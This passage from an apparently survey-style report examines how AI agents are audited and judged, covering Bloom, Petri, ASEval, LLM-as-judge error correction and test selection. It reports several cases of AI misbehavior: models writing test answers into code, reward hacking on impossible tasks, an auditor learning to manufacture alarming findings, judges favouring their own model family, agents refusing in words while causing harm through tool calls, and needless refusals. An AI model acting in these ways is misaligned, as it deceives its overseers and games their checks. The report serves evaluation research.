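To check whether Bloom responds to real differences in behaviour, Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to behave oddly in one of ten ways, and hid the instructions from the judge and from the model playing the user. They measured each altered model and its unaltered baseline three times, with 50 runs per suite. Bloom distinguished the altered model from its baseline for nine of the ten behaviours, even without example conversations.

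| Trait | Elicitation rate, baseline | Elicitation rate, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the dignity of objects | near 0% | 68–72% |
| Defers to users who are wrong | about 0% | 43–45% |
| Writes test answers directly into code | about 39% | 86–87% |
| Promotes itself (with example conversations) | about 65% | about 57% |

The exception was self-promotion. After reading the conversations, Gupta and colleagues concluded that the baseline already promoted itself about as much as the altered model, so there was no difference to detect. That is plausible, but the scenarios may also have contributed. According to Bloom's summaries, both versions promoted themselves when prompted to, in the altered model's case by a request to compare itself with human alternatives. The altered model's hidden instruction was only to show a subtle bias in borderline cases, which would be hard to see when a model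 is openly prompted to promote itself.

The experiment is a fairly easy test. The researchers used the same description to instruct the altered model and to generate the scenarios, so the scenarios targeted exactly the behaviour the model had been told to show. Most of the differences were also very large. A company deciding whether to release a new version is more likely to face a smaller change, such as from 10% to 15%, and the experiment gives little indication of whether Bloom would detect that. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a study of how to measure propensities, uses a finer check that gives each model seven graded instructions, ranging from a strong bias in one direction, through neutral, to a strong bias in the other. Testing Bloom with instructions graded in the same way would show how small a difference it can detect.

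### When another model writes or plays the scenarios

Gupta and colleagues also replaced the models inside Bloom. To test the ideation stage, they had four models each generate 100 political questions intended to reveal bias in a target. Most questions from Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 were requests for opinions, while most from GPT-5 and Kimi K2 were about policy. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral in tone, Grok generated many more with a Democratic slant than any other model, and Kimi generated more with a conservative slant. A target that answers neutral questions fairly but adopts the slant of loaded ones would therefore appear less biased on GPT-5's set than on Grok's.

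The choice of model to play the user also affects the results, even when the scenarios are the same. For three of the altered models, Gupta and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios with Opus 4.1 and had four models act them out. One altered model was supposed to become increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. Its average score was only about one point above the baseline's when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points when the other three did. A team that used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the hidden instruction had almost no effect.

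Petri is sensitive in the same way. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested for reward hacking (here, using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks). They ran 20 audits per condition and varied the material the auditor could consult. With Grok 4.5 as both auditor and target, the average score was 4.8 out of 10, but it fell to 1.3 when the auditor could browse a real software project for inspiration. With GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok, the average rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read Grok's earlier attempts at a related benchmark, along with the benchmark's abstract. Supplying the abstract alone had most of the effect, perhaps because it gave the auditor a better idea of what to look for.

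A developer could try to train a better auditor, but the reward must be chosen carefully. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for conversations that scored as more concerning on Petri's scale, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations. They also had to include targets that had nothing wrong with them to keep false alarms rare.

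### Security tests that run on a real system

In Bloom and Petri, a model makes up the tool results, so nothing the target does has real effects. A test of whether an agent will delete files or leak passwords is more convincing if the agent has real files to delete. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) generates security tests that run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use a computer's files and command line.

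The pipeline first has several models write harmless multi-turn tasks, such as organising files or reviewing documents, along with the commands that set up a workspace for each. A program checks that the commands are well formed, the files mentioned exist and the web addresses work. It repairs or discards tasks that fail, then runs each remaining set-up in an isolated environment to confirm that it works. A judge then removes near-duplicates, and another model adds something to each task that could lead the agent to do a specific kind of harm.

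Each test then runs in a fresh container, a sealed-off software environment. A judge reads the full trajectory and counts a failure only if the agent's observable actions caused the intended harm. This catches an agent that refuses in words but causes the harm through its tool calls. The judge disagreed with human labels on seven of 200 trajectories.

The finished suite has 2,254 cases, of which 742 are harmless tasks and 1,512 contain a risk. Of the risky cases, 786 use techniques known from work on chatbots and 726 use new ones designed for agents. Ma and colleagues tested OpenClaw with eleven different models and ran each risky case three times. On average, the known techniques caused at least one failure in 22.9% of cases and the new ones in 47.4%. Most of the agents completed more than 90% of the harmless tasks, so broken set-ups don't explain the failures.

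A case counts as a failure if any of its three runs fails, so the rate is higher than a single run would give, as with pass@k. The new techniques caused failures in all three runs in only 21.8% of cases. Combining the published figures for one, two and three failures gives an average failure rate per run of about 34% for the new techniques and 15% for the known ones.

Ma and colleagues raised the measured failure rate from 22.9% to 47.4% without changing any of the agents. Each figure is the failure rate on a particular set of tests, so neither can be taken as the agents' failure rate in general.

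### What the rate is a rate of

An elicitation rate measures how often a behaviour appears in conversations designed to bring it out, not how often it appears in ordinary use. An 88% rate for delusional sycophancy does not mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro encouraged delusions in 88% of all its conversations, or even of those with deluded people. One instance of a model wrote the scenarios to elicit the behaviour, and another steered the conversation towards it. Real users have other aims, and most never raise such a subject. The rate can be distorted further if the target suspects that it is being tested.

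Gupta and colleagues use the rate mainly to compare models and don't present it as an estimate of real frequency. They advise citing it with the full configuration that produced it. They argue that if every model is tested under the same settings, the generator's quirks affect them all, so the differences between models remain meaningful.

This works only if changing the generator shifts all the models by similar amounts. The peppiness experiment shows it may not, because the gap between the two targets depended on which model played the user.

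Gupta and colleagues tested the argument more directly on models' tendency to favour themselves when judging. They ranked four Claude models repeatedly, changing one setting at a time, and used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed. Kendall's W is 1 if all the rankings are identical.

| Setting varied | Kendall's W |
|---|---|
| Number of example conversations (0 to 4) | 0.66 |
| Maximum length of the conversation (1, 2, 5 or 10 turns) | 0.63 |
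| Reasoning effort of the model running the test (four levels) | 0.38 |

They describe the rankings as mostly robust to the first two settings and more sensitive to the third. But four random rankings of four models give an average W of 0.25, so 0.38 is only slightly better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the least bias in nearly every configuration, and if one model always comes last while the other three fall in random order, W averages about 0.7. The higher values of 0.66 and 0.63 are therefore what one would expect if Bloom could reliably identify the least biased model but could not put the other three in order.

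One caption in the report says that Sonnet 4.5 was lowest in every configuration. This can't be true of the four reasoning effort levels, because a model that was lowest at all four would by itself make W at least 0.6.

Bloom reproduced Anthropic's earlier published ranking of these four models, which came from a different test. However, the researchers gave Bloom four example conversations modelled on that test, so the agreement is better evidence that Bloom can imitate an existing method than that independent methods agree.

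Slater and colleagues' results for sycophancy, which in their audits meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user, show how far a comparison between two models can move:

| Auditor | Material for the auditor | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 5.70 | 3.35 |
| Grok 4.5 | None | 7.40 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A software project | 4.10 | 5.00 |
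| Grok 4.5 | A software project | 6.50 | 2.80 |

Without extra material, DeepSeek scores worse than Grok with either auditor, but the gap is twice as large when Grok is the auditor. When GPT-5.6 Sol can consult a software project, Grok scores worse than DeepSeek. This reversal could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. The change in the gap, from 2.35 points in Grok's favour to 0.90 in DeepSeek's, is less likely to be due to chance because it is about three times its standard error.

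Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured the influence of each role by testing many combinations of target, auditor and judge on a set of Norwegian safety scenarios. The target mattered most, explaining about 52% of the variation in scores that the other two roles left unexplained, compared with 28% for the auditor and 25% for the judge. (Each percentage has a different base, so they don't add up to 100%.) Judges disagreed mainly about how high or low scores should be overall, and most of that disagreement cancels when comparing two targets. The auditor's influence did not cancel. The strongest auditor made even the safe models fail, and the differences between them largely disappeared. The auditor best at exposing faults can therefore be a bad choice for comparing models.

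Comparisons between agents are more reliable when the differences are large. The known and new techniques in ASEval form two quite different sets of tests, but the eleven agents rank similarly on both, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The four safest agents are in the same order on both. In the middle of the ranking, where the rates are close together, the agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash drops from fifth safest to eighth. The same model wrote the risky part of both sets and judged the results, so tests from an independent generator might produce a less similar ranking.

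Bloom normally writes new scenarios each time it runs, even with the same configuration. Meridian Labs now lets users save the scenarios as text files, edit them and reuse them, so they can run a paired comparison of an old and a new version. The model playing the user will still respond differently to each target. Conversations about the same behaviour also tend to have similar scores, so *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) warns that its 1,500 paired audits, which covered only 15 kinds of failure, are not independent.

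Slater and colleagues recommend piloting an audit with several auditor models before relying on it. A team deciding whether to release a new version could go further and run the old and new versions on the same saved scenarios with at least two auditors. If every auditor finds the new version clearly worse, the choice of auditor probably doesn't explain the difference. If they disagree, the team should read the conversations before deciding which version is safer.

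## Studies of automatic judges

An oracle can miss a fault or report one that isn't there, and both errors distort the rates in the last two sections. Researchers measure these errors by comparing an oracle's verdicts with those of people who read the same runs, or by giving it runs with planted faults.

### Programs, people and models as oracles

A program that inspects the database or the tool calls costs almost nothing to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it applies a rule exactly as its author wrote it. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) scored tool calls with a program and had a person check 120 records. The person agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores overall, but with only 82.5% of those for arguments, because the program penalised extra arguments that the tool permits. The program also compares only argument names, not values, so a call that changed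 Bob's reservation instead of Alice's would get full marks.

People can take context into account, but their verdicts depend on what they are asked. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 customer-service conversations for satisfaction. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations the panel rated satisfactory and in 57.3% of all 150, so the ratings did not indicate whether the agent had succeeded. People who look for faults also overlook some. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently read 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, including 8 in which both found defects.

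A model can read thousands of conversations and answer questions that a program can't, such as whether a user clearly agreed to a price. Hybrid oracles give the model only those questions and use programs for the rest. In AgenTest, programs check ownership, argument values and the order of calls, and they made 492 of the 579 checks (85%) in the tests with plain requests. If the model judge quotes evidence that isn't in the trajectory, the check stays undecided. On τ²-bench's shop tasks, a judge's opinion counts only if the final database is correct.

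### AgenTest's oracle and three others

Quan and colleagues compared the violations that each method's own oracle reported with the ones they confirmed by reading the runs. These are the figures for the DeepSeek agents:

| Method | Reported | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTest | 195 | 161 | 82.6% |
| IntellAgent | 200 | 93 | 46.5% |
| τ²-bench | 28 | 7 | 25.0% |
| MANTRA | 281 | 16 | 5.7% |

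Precision is the share of reports that are correct. The oracles of τ²-bench and MANTRA may still serve their intended purposes despite their low precision. τ²-bench checks whether the agent completed the task, so it fails an agent that needlessly refuses a request, even if the refusal breaks no rule. MANTRA sends the agent a single message, with no simulated user to answer questions, and tells it not to ask for confirmation. If the agent stops to ask anyway, MANTRA's checks may report the missing tool calls, but Quan and colleagues didn't count this as a violation.

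Precision also depends on how many runs contain a fault. Judging by confirmed reports, about 11% of AgenTest's runs did, compared with about 2.5% of τ²-bench's and MANTRA's. At 2.5%, only about half the reports from an oracle with AgenTest's error rates would be correct. IntellAgent is a closer comparison because it used the same judge model and about 9% of its conversations had a confirmed fault. By the same calculation, AgenTest's oracle would have a precision of 80% at that rate, well above IntellAgent's 46.5%.

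For the other three oracles, the comparison covers false alarms but not misses. The researchers who confirmed the reports had also built AgenTest.

### Bloom's judge and human scores

Bloom's judge gives scores instead of verdicts, so Gupta and colleagues tested its accuracy by comparing its scores with human ones. They scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and had 11 models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1's correlation runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. Both Claude models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes.

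A judge that scored every transcript two points too low would have a perfect rank correlation but would get the elicitation rate wrong, since that rate counts scores of 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups. This suggests it is more reliable for judging a model that clearly encourages delusions or clearly doesn't than a new version that is slightly worse than the old one.

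The judges also differed in consistency. When the researchers submitted the same transcripts five times, the Claude models gave nearly the same scores each time, and Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially in tests of self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning. A team can average several scores from an inconsistent judge, but this doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

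### What judges miss in a trajectory

Reading the wrong part of a run can make a judge look better than it is. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk with a scripted agent that always follows the procedure. A program altered one step at a time to create 300 faulty runs, which Mohammadi mixed with 100 faultless ones. In four of the six fault types, the agent's final reply stays the same. For example, the agent issues a refund without checking eligibility and then tells the customer about it as usual.

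A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the faultless versions of the same runs just as often, because the request and reply were identical. Measuring only how many faults the judge caught would therefore have wrongly suggested that it could detect them.

When Mohammadi showed the same model the whole trajectory and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 faultless runs. However, it rarely checked the reply against the steps. In one type of fault, the agent adds an invented statement to its reply, such as that it has cancelled a subscription. Of the four wordings used for this statement, the judge caught one 8 times out of 8, and the other three only once in 42 cases altogether. A majority vote over three verdicts tripled the time per run without a measurable gain,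 because the judge usually made the same mistake in all three. The model was small (Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters), and a frontier model would probably do better, but no model could detect from the reply alone that the agent skipped a check before a refund if the reply is the same either way.

The judge's instructions affected how well it detected errors in tool arguments. One fault in Mohammadi's study is a call with an invented product code. The judge caught all 50 cases when told to check each step, although it misdescribed 35 of them as calls to the wrong tool. It caught 32 when it was given the same steps but told to judge only the reply.

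Verma and colleagues had six models, ranging from an open model with 20 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, score tool calls for the choice of tools, the arguments, the order and the coverage of the request. On the hardest requests, when the judges had no reference answer, each judge's average agreement with a scoring program was between 78% and 80%. They conclude that a more capable judge can't exceed this level. But the instructions told the judges to start from full marks. If a judge gives every call full marks, its agreement with the program equals the calls' average score, so the judges could have reached similar figures without examining the calls closely. Starting from half marks raised agreement by 0.4 to 5.6 points, with the largest gains for the weakest models' calls.

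Bodhwani and colleagues tested whether a judge can identify the better agent, which is the decision a company would actually use it for. They ran 25 configurations of agents on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, had Claude Opus 4.8 score the full conversations, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the benchmark's own checks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were less than ten points apart, as those of successive versions of the same agent often will be, the judge ranked the worse one higher in 31% of pairs, compared with under 1% when the rates were further apart. Averaging four judges left the error at 31%, because they tended to be wrong about the same pairs. Leaving a pair undecided when the gap in scores was within the noise reduced the error to 14.8% of the remaining pairs.

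### Judges and their own model family

Some judges favour models from their own company. Bodhwani and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 gave agents higher scores than GPT-5.5 did, and that the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others on a scale of 1 to 7. They attribute this to Opus favouring other Claude models, but GPT-5.5 scoring Claude agents too low could also explain it.

In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges of complaint-handling conversations favoured models from their own family, though GPT-5 did so the least. *K-Bench* (2026), which uses real requests to scientific agents, hid the models' names from the judges. One judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, still ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from its own family, second of nine, while the other two judges ranked Luna fourth.

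Only some judges show self-preference bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) gave 20 judges pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down the most. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a reanalysis in which only about half of the reported cases of self-preference held up under a stricter test. It also cites a study in which strong judges preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were right.

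A team therefore can't subtract a standard amount for family bias. The bias probably matters little when both versions of an agent run on models from the same family, since it would help both. It matters more when a company is deciding whether to change supplier. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a judge from outside the candidate's family.

### Correcting a reported failure rate

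If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the failure rate that the judge reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Let f be the true failure rate, s the share of failed runs that the judge reports, and a the share of acceptable runs that it reports by mistake. The reported rate r is then the sum of the correct reports and the false alarms:

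r = f × s + (1 − f) × a

Solving for f gives

f = (r − a) / (s − a)

AgenTest's oracle reported violations in 195 of 1,512 runs (12.9%). Of these reports, 34 were false alarms, and the oracle missed 2 violations, so 163 runs had a violation and 1,349 did not. Therefore s = 161/163 = 98.8% and a = 34/1,349 = 2.5%, and the corrected rate is (12.9 − 2.5)/(98.8 − 2.5) = 10.8%. The researchers already knew this rate (163/1,512) because they had read every run. The formula is useful for later runs that nobody reads.

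Reports from the same oracle would be much less likely to be correct if the agent made fewer errors. Suppose the agent errs in 100 of 10,000 runs, or 1%. The oracle would report 99 of those runs, but also about 250 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 99 of its 349 reports, or 28%, would be correct.

False alarms can also block a release. With this oracle, even an agent that makes no mistakes would miss the airline's threshold of 98 passes in 100 runs about 46% of the time.

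The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new runs as on the runs used to measure them. AgenTest's results suggest that the rates can differ even within one experiment. In the tests with plain requests, the reviewers confirmed only 19 of 38 reports, compared with 142 of 157 in the tests with strategies. The confirmed share was lower partly because plain requests caused fewer violations, but the false-alarm rate was also higher, at about 3.9% compared with 1.7%. Using the rate from the strategy tests to correct the plain ones would have given an estimated failure rate of 6%, when the true figure was about 4%.

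The error is more dangerous when a team compares two versions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on exam questions. With one judge, s − a was 0.18 for one model's biology answers and 0.53 for the other's. The formula divides by s − a, which is small when the judge is weak, so a small mistake in the error rates then causes a large one in the result. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the better model look worse, and the interval excluded the true value. A team should therefore label runs from both the old and the new version.

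### Using a judge in a release gate

The error rates come from a sample that people label by hand, so they are uncertain too. For n test runs and a labelled sample of g acceptable and b failed runs, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√( r(1 − r)/n + (1 − f)² × a(1 − a)/g + f² × s(1 − s)/b ) / (s − a)

Suppose the judge flags 35 of the airline's 1,000 test runs as failures. In the labelled sample, it wrongly flagged 5 of 200 acceptable runs and missed 1 of 50 failures. Correcting for these errors gives a failure rate of 1.0%. Lee and colleagues' interval, which includes an adjustment for small samples, runs from 0% to 3.4%. If the airline treated the judge's error rates as exactly known, the upper end would be 2.5%, and the airline might release a version that needed more testing.

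More test runs would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled runs. Even with unlimited test runs, the upper end would be about 3%. Labelling 2,000 acceptable runs would lower it to 2.6%, but a person would have to read them all. When failures are rare, it takes less work to have a person read the 35 runs that the judge reported. About ten of them would be real failures, and once the person has dismissed the false alarms, the estimate only needs correcting for failures the judge missed. The upper end would then be about 2%.

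A comparison can be useless if the sample is too small. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared two conditions with 48 labels each, and the interval for the corrected difference ran from −15 to +20 percentage points. In *Noisy but Valid* (2026), Feng, Shen and colleagues study how to certify that a failure rate is below a safety limit, and they also find that having to estimate the judge's errors makes this much harder.

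The labelled sample has to include runs that the judge passed, since its misses are among them. If only 1% of runs fail, a random sample of 300 will contain about three failures, too few to measure the miss rate. The team can add old failures or planted ones, but planted faults may be easier to catch. In Mohammadi's experiment, the step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a real model ran the support desk, the judge caught only 6 of the 13 runs in which a program found the same type of fault.

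Correcting a judge's scores doesn't help if the release gate doesn't use them. Zhang and colleagues studied the automatic gate of an ordering agent for a coffee chain in Singapore. In a batch of 100 simulated conversations, the gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge had detected many such problems, and in a set of 220 conversations it noted a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form had no category for faults in confirming orders or keeping track of the cart, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about them under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the judge's scores or notes, and it blocked a version only if the agent crashed, gave no response or failed a fixed check. Running a few conversations with known defects through the whole gate would have shown that the judge's findings had no effect on its decisions.

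Adding a judge must not weaken the fixed checks. If a program finds that the agent changed a booking for someone who doesn't own it, the run should fail however the judge scores the conversation. If a gate averaged the two results, a high score for politeness could offset a charge to a stranger's card. Among the deliberately weakened agents that Bodhwani and colleagues tested, people gave the highest satisfaction rating to one that had been cut off in the middle of its task.

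The program can also be wrong. One test, for example, failed Opus 4.5 for finding a legitimate loophole. In such cases the team should correct the check and apply it again to the saved runs of both versions. If the team lets the judge excuse individual runs instead, the faulty check stays in place, and the judge may also excuse a run that the check was right to fail.

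## Experiments on choosing, ordering and running tests within a budget

Even with a perfect oracle, few teams can run every test after every change. In Bhardwaj's example, a single check of a suite with 50 scenarios, at 100 runs each, takes 5,000 runs, and some teams change their code several times a day. Teams usually run only part of the suite, and the right part depends on what they want to know.

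To estimate the overall pass rate, the airline needs tests that represent the whole suite. An engineer debugging the agent would prefer the tests most likely to fail. To check that the agent still leaves Bob's booking alone, the airline has to run the test for that behavior, which a sample might omit.

### Choosing tests by their text

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared 14 strategies for choosing tests on ten public benchmarks, each with published results for 12 to 101 agents. For each strategy, they chose a tenth, a fifth or half of a benchmark's tasks and compared an agent's published results on those tasks with its result on the full set, without running any agents themselves. The strategies use only the text of the tasks and labels such as the name of the software project, so they also work for an agent with no test history.

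Category partition groups the tasks by visible features, which for bug reports include the project, the length of the report and whether it contains an error trace. The method then takes one task from each category in turn, longest first, until the budget runs out.

Diversity selection starts with a random task and repeatedly adds the task least like any chosen so far. One version compares the words in the tasks. Another, called adaptive random, compares the tasks' embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers.

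The judged-difficulty method has Claude Sonnet 5 read each task without seeing any agent's results. The model rates coding tasks from 1 to 4 on each of five factors, such as how hard the bug is to locate and how large the fix will be. The method then picks the tasks with the highest total ratings.

These are the median results for 13 agents on 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The full set costs $225.

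| Strategy | Cost | Error in pass rate (points) | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $45 | 3.3 | 27.4 |
| Diversity of words | $41 | 5.8 | 22.7 |
| Adaptive random | $46 | 2.1 | 27.4 |
| Category partition | $47 | 1.8 | 29.0 |
| Judged difficulty | $80 | 25.8 | 53.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex solved 364 of the 500 tasks, or 72.8%. It solved 72 of the 100 tasks chosen by category partition, an error of 0.8 points. It solved only 47 of the 100 tasks that the judge rated hardest, so estimating its overall pass rate from those tasks gives a figure 25.8 points too low. Adding more tasks reduces this error slowly, because the easy ones come last. With half the suite, the median error is still 11.2 points.

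A team that wants to find failures and also estimate how often the agent fails can choose tasks at random, with hard tasks more likely to be selected. If hard tasks have a 40% chance of selection and easy ones 10%, counting each easy result four times as heavily as each hard one removes the bias from oversampling hard tasks.

### How good the choices really are

The 0.8-point error is partly luck, since about one in five random sets of 100 tasks would come as close for this agent. The median error of 1.8 points is also less impressive than it looks, because category partition produces one set of tasks per benchmark, so all 13 agents took the same 100 tasks. About a third of random sets would do as well for an agent like GPT-5.2 Codex. Across the ten benchmarks, category partition beat random choice by a statistically significant margin, but the calculation treats 298 agent-benchmark pairs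 as independent, and 101 come from a single benchmark.

Category partition also has a built-in bias toward small categories. It divides SWE-bench Verified into 89 categories, 30 of which contain just one task. A sample of 100 takes one task from each category and a second from eleven of them. The 30 single-task categories therefore make up 6% of the suite but 30% of the sample, while the five largest categories hold 35.4% of the suite and supply at most ten of the sampled tasks. Taking the longest task first adds to the distortion, since agents often fail long tasks more. In one group of Django reports, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 15% of the shortest and 50% of the longest.

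On SWE-bench Verified, these distortions seem to have roughly cancelled out. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, category partition had a median error of 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice. Its error also doesn't reliably shrink as the sample grows. With half of SWE-bench Verified sampled, category partition was off by 2.8 points and random choice by 1.6. Random choice is the safer default for estimating a pass rate because its error is predictable.

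Choosing hard tasks helps less than the number of failures suggests, because hard tasks cost more to run. Testing on tasks chosen by judged difficulty costs $80 and finds 53 failures, while the same money would run about 178 random tasks and find about 49. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, judged difficulty found fewer failures per dollar than random choice. It is more useful when a team is limited by the number of runs rather than by money. Judging all 500 tasks costs about $8, and a team can reuse the ratings for every later agent.

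Many of the failures it finds also existed before the change. An agent may never have solved the hardest tasks, and if both versions fail a task, the failure isn't evidence that the change did harm.

No strategy helps much when the suite is small. The study includes 50 tasks from τ-bench's airline domain. A random fifth of them, or ten tasks, gave a median error of 10.8 points.

### Choosing tests by how the agent behaved

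A team that has already run its full suite can use the trajectories of those runs, as well as the text of the tasks, to choose tasks for later runs. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) group the tasks by how many of the earlier runs solved them, and give each group its proportional share of the subset. A program removes words that reveal the result, such as "passed", from each trajectory, and a model then turns the trajectory into an embedding. Within each group, they pick the tasks whose embeddings are closest to the group's average, which are the tasks on which the agent behaved typically.

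Their data are 31,779 trajectories from 58 runs of coding agents. They always chose the subset from earlier runs and checked it against later ones. To study changes of model and changes of agent framework, they drew 1,000 artificial suites of 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the median error in percentage points:

| How the tasks were chosen | New model, 25 tasks | New model, 50 tasks | New framework, 25 tasks | New framework, 50 tasks |
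|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.3 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| At random within groups | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Closest to the group's average | 4.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Running a tenth of the tasks gives a median error below 5 points and uses about a tenth of the tokens. Most of the improvement comes from grouping tasks by their past results, which takes a few lines of code and no embeddings.

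The embeddings do more to prevent unrepresentative subsets. One random draw within groups picked 12 tasks that an agent running on Kimi K2 had solved, giving an estimated pass rate of 100% when the true rate was 43%. The embedding method's subset gave 42%. For subsets of 25 tasks, the method's largest error on any later run was typically about 9 percentage points, compared with 15 or 16 for a one-in-twenty unlucky draw within groups.

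A subset of typical tasks tends to miss unusual failures. Ayyad and colleagues suggest that teams changing an agent's architecture reserve a tenth of the subset for the most unusual tasks.

### Could a subset reveal a two-point regression?

If an agent passes 70% of the tests in a 500-test suite, estimating its pass rate from a random 50 gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/50) × √(450/499), or about 6 points. The second factor is a small correction for sampling from a finite suite. An error of 4.3 points from 25 tasks is clearly better, but neither subset would reveal a two-point drop in the pass rate.

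Suppose the team knows the old version's pass rate exactly and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. With the embedding method's typical error of 4.3 points, the team can raise an alarm only when the subset's pass rate drops by about 7 points. A true fall of two points would trigger an alarm about 12% of the time with this method and 9% of the time with the random sample of 50. The fall would have to be about 13 points with the embedding method, or 18 with the random sample, to be caught nine times in ten.

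Running both versions on the same subset might help, because the part of the error that comes from the choice of tasks would cancel. Ayyad and colleagues measured errors in the pass rate, not in the change between versions, so the size of this benefit is unclear, but it is probably small after a change of model. In their data, two runs with different models had different results on an average of 21% of tasks. That alone gives a comparison on 50 tasks a standard error of √(0.21/50), or about 6.5 points.

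One run of the full suite wouldn't be enough to detect a two-point difference either. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that this takes nine runs, which would cost about $2,000 per version at $225 a run. A small subset is better suited to catching large breakages, such as a tool that has stopped working.

### Behaviour that gets worse while the average improves

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) compared a coding agent running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet with the same agent running on the stronger Claude 4.5 Opus. The agent solved 71.4% of SWE-bench Verified problems with Sonnet and 76.8% with Opus. But when the researchers divided the problems into 52 groups, each made up of problems on which the agent had behaved similarly, it did worse with Opus in seven of them.

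Their tool looks for such groups without running the whole suite. It runs one to four problems from each group on the new version, compares the results and trajectories with the old ones, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have worsened. Muse and colleagues scored each ranking by how quickly someone working down the list would find the worsened groups. For the change from Sonnet to Opus, the tool scored 0.60 with four problems per group but only 0.47 with one, against 0.41 for a random order. Running four problems from each of the 52 groups takes 208 runs, or two-fifths of the suite, so much of the reduction in runs is lost in getting a good ranking.

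Some of the seven groups may have worsened by chance, because a group counts as worse if it has even one more failure than before. The tool also builds groups in which nearly every problem had the same result under the old version. If the old version solved every problem in a group, the group's result can't improve, and one chance failure will make it count as worse.

Tests for behaviours that a company already knows are critical should run regardless of what the selection method picks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite of high-value cases and past failures, which is rerun after every change to the model, the prompts or the underlying documents. The airline's suite would include Alice's request and a test for missing confirmations.

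### Clean environments and parallel runs

Resets between runs are sometimes incomplete. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), a study of instructions for research agents, the cloud service sometimes reused a container and cleared only the working directory, leaving installed packages and temporary files behind. Nobody had recorded which runs shared a container, so the researchers couldn't tell which ones had benefited. They recommend a fresh, isolated environment for every run. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of agents that operate a desktop computer, also keeps the agent and the desktop in separate sandboxes, so that the agent's code plays no part in setting up or scoring a task.

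Running tests in parallel saves time but can change the results. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), parallel runs shared the available bandwidth, so downloads took longer and the agents had less time to work before the limit. Removing the time and memory limits raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, by 5 to 10 points. If a team ran four tests at a time on the old version and forty at a time on the new one, it could see a regression that the agent didn't cause. Both versions should have the same limits and the same number of parallel runs. Alternating between them also helps keep a change at the provider from affecting only one version.

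Time limits don't affect all models equally. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which reports experiments with small coding agents, the time limit stopped 12.6% of the larger model's runs on one set of tasks but only 0.3% of the smaller model's. Under a tight limit, a change that only makes an agent faster can raise its pass rate.

Other runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) attributes roughly 27% of the Terminal-Bench runs it examined to infrastructure problems, such as crashes and login errors, and excludes them from its analysis. It keeps the runs that timed out and grades whatever the agent had finished, and 11.8% of those runs passed. A team should set its rules for excluding and grading runs before it sees the results, and repeat the runs it excludes. If the crashes happen only with the new version, the team should investigate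 them, because the agent may be the cause.

### Tests without a live model

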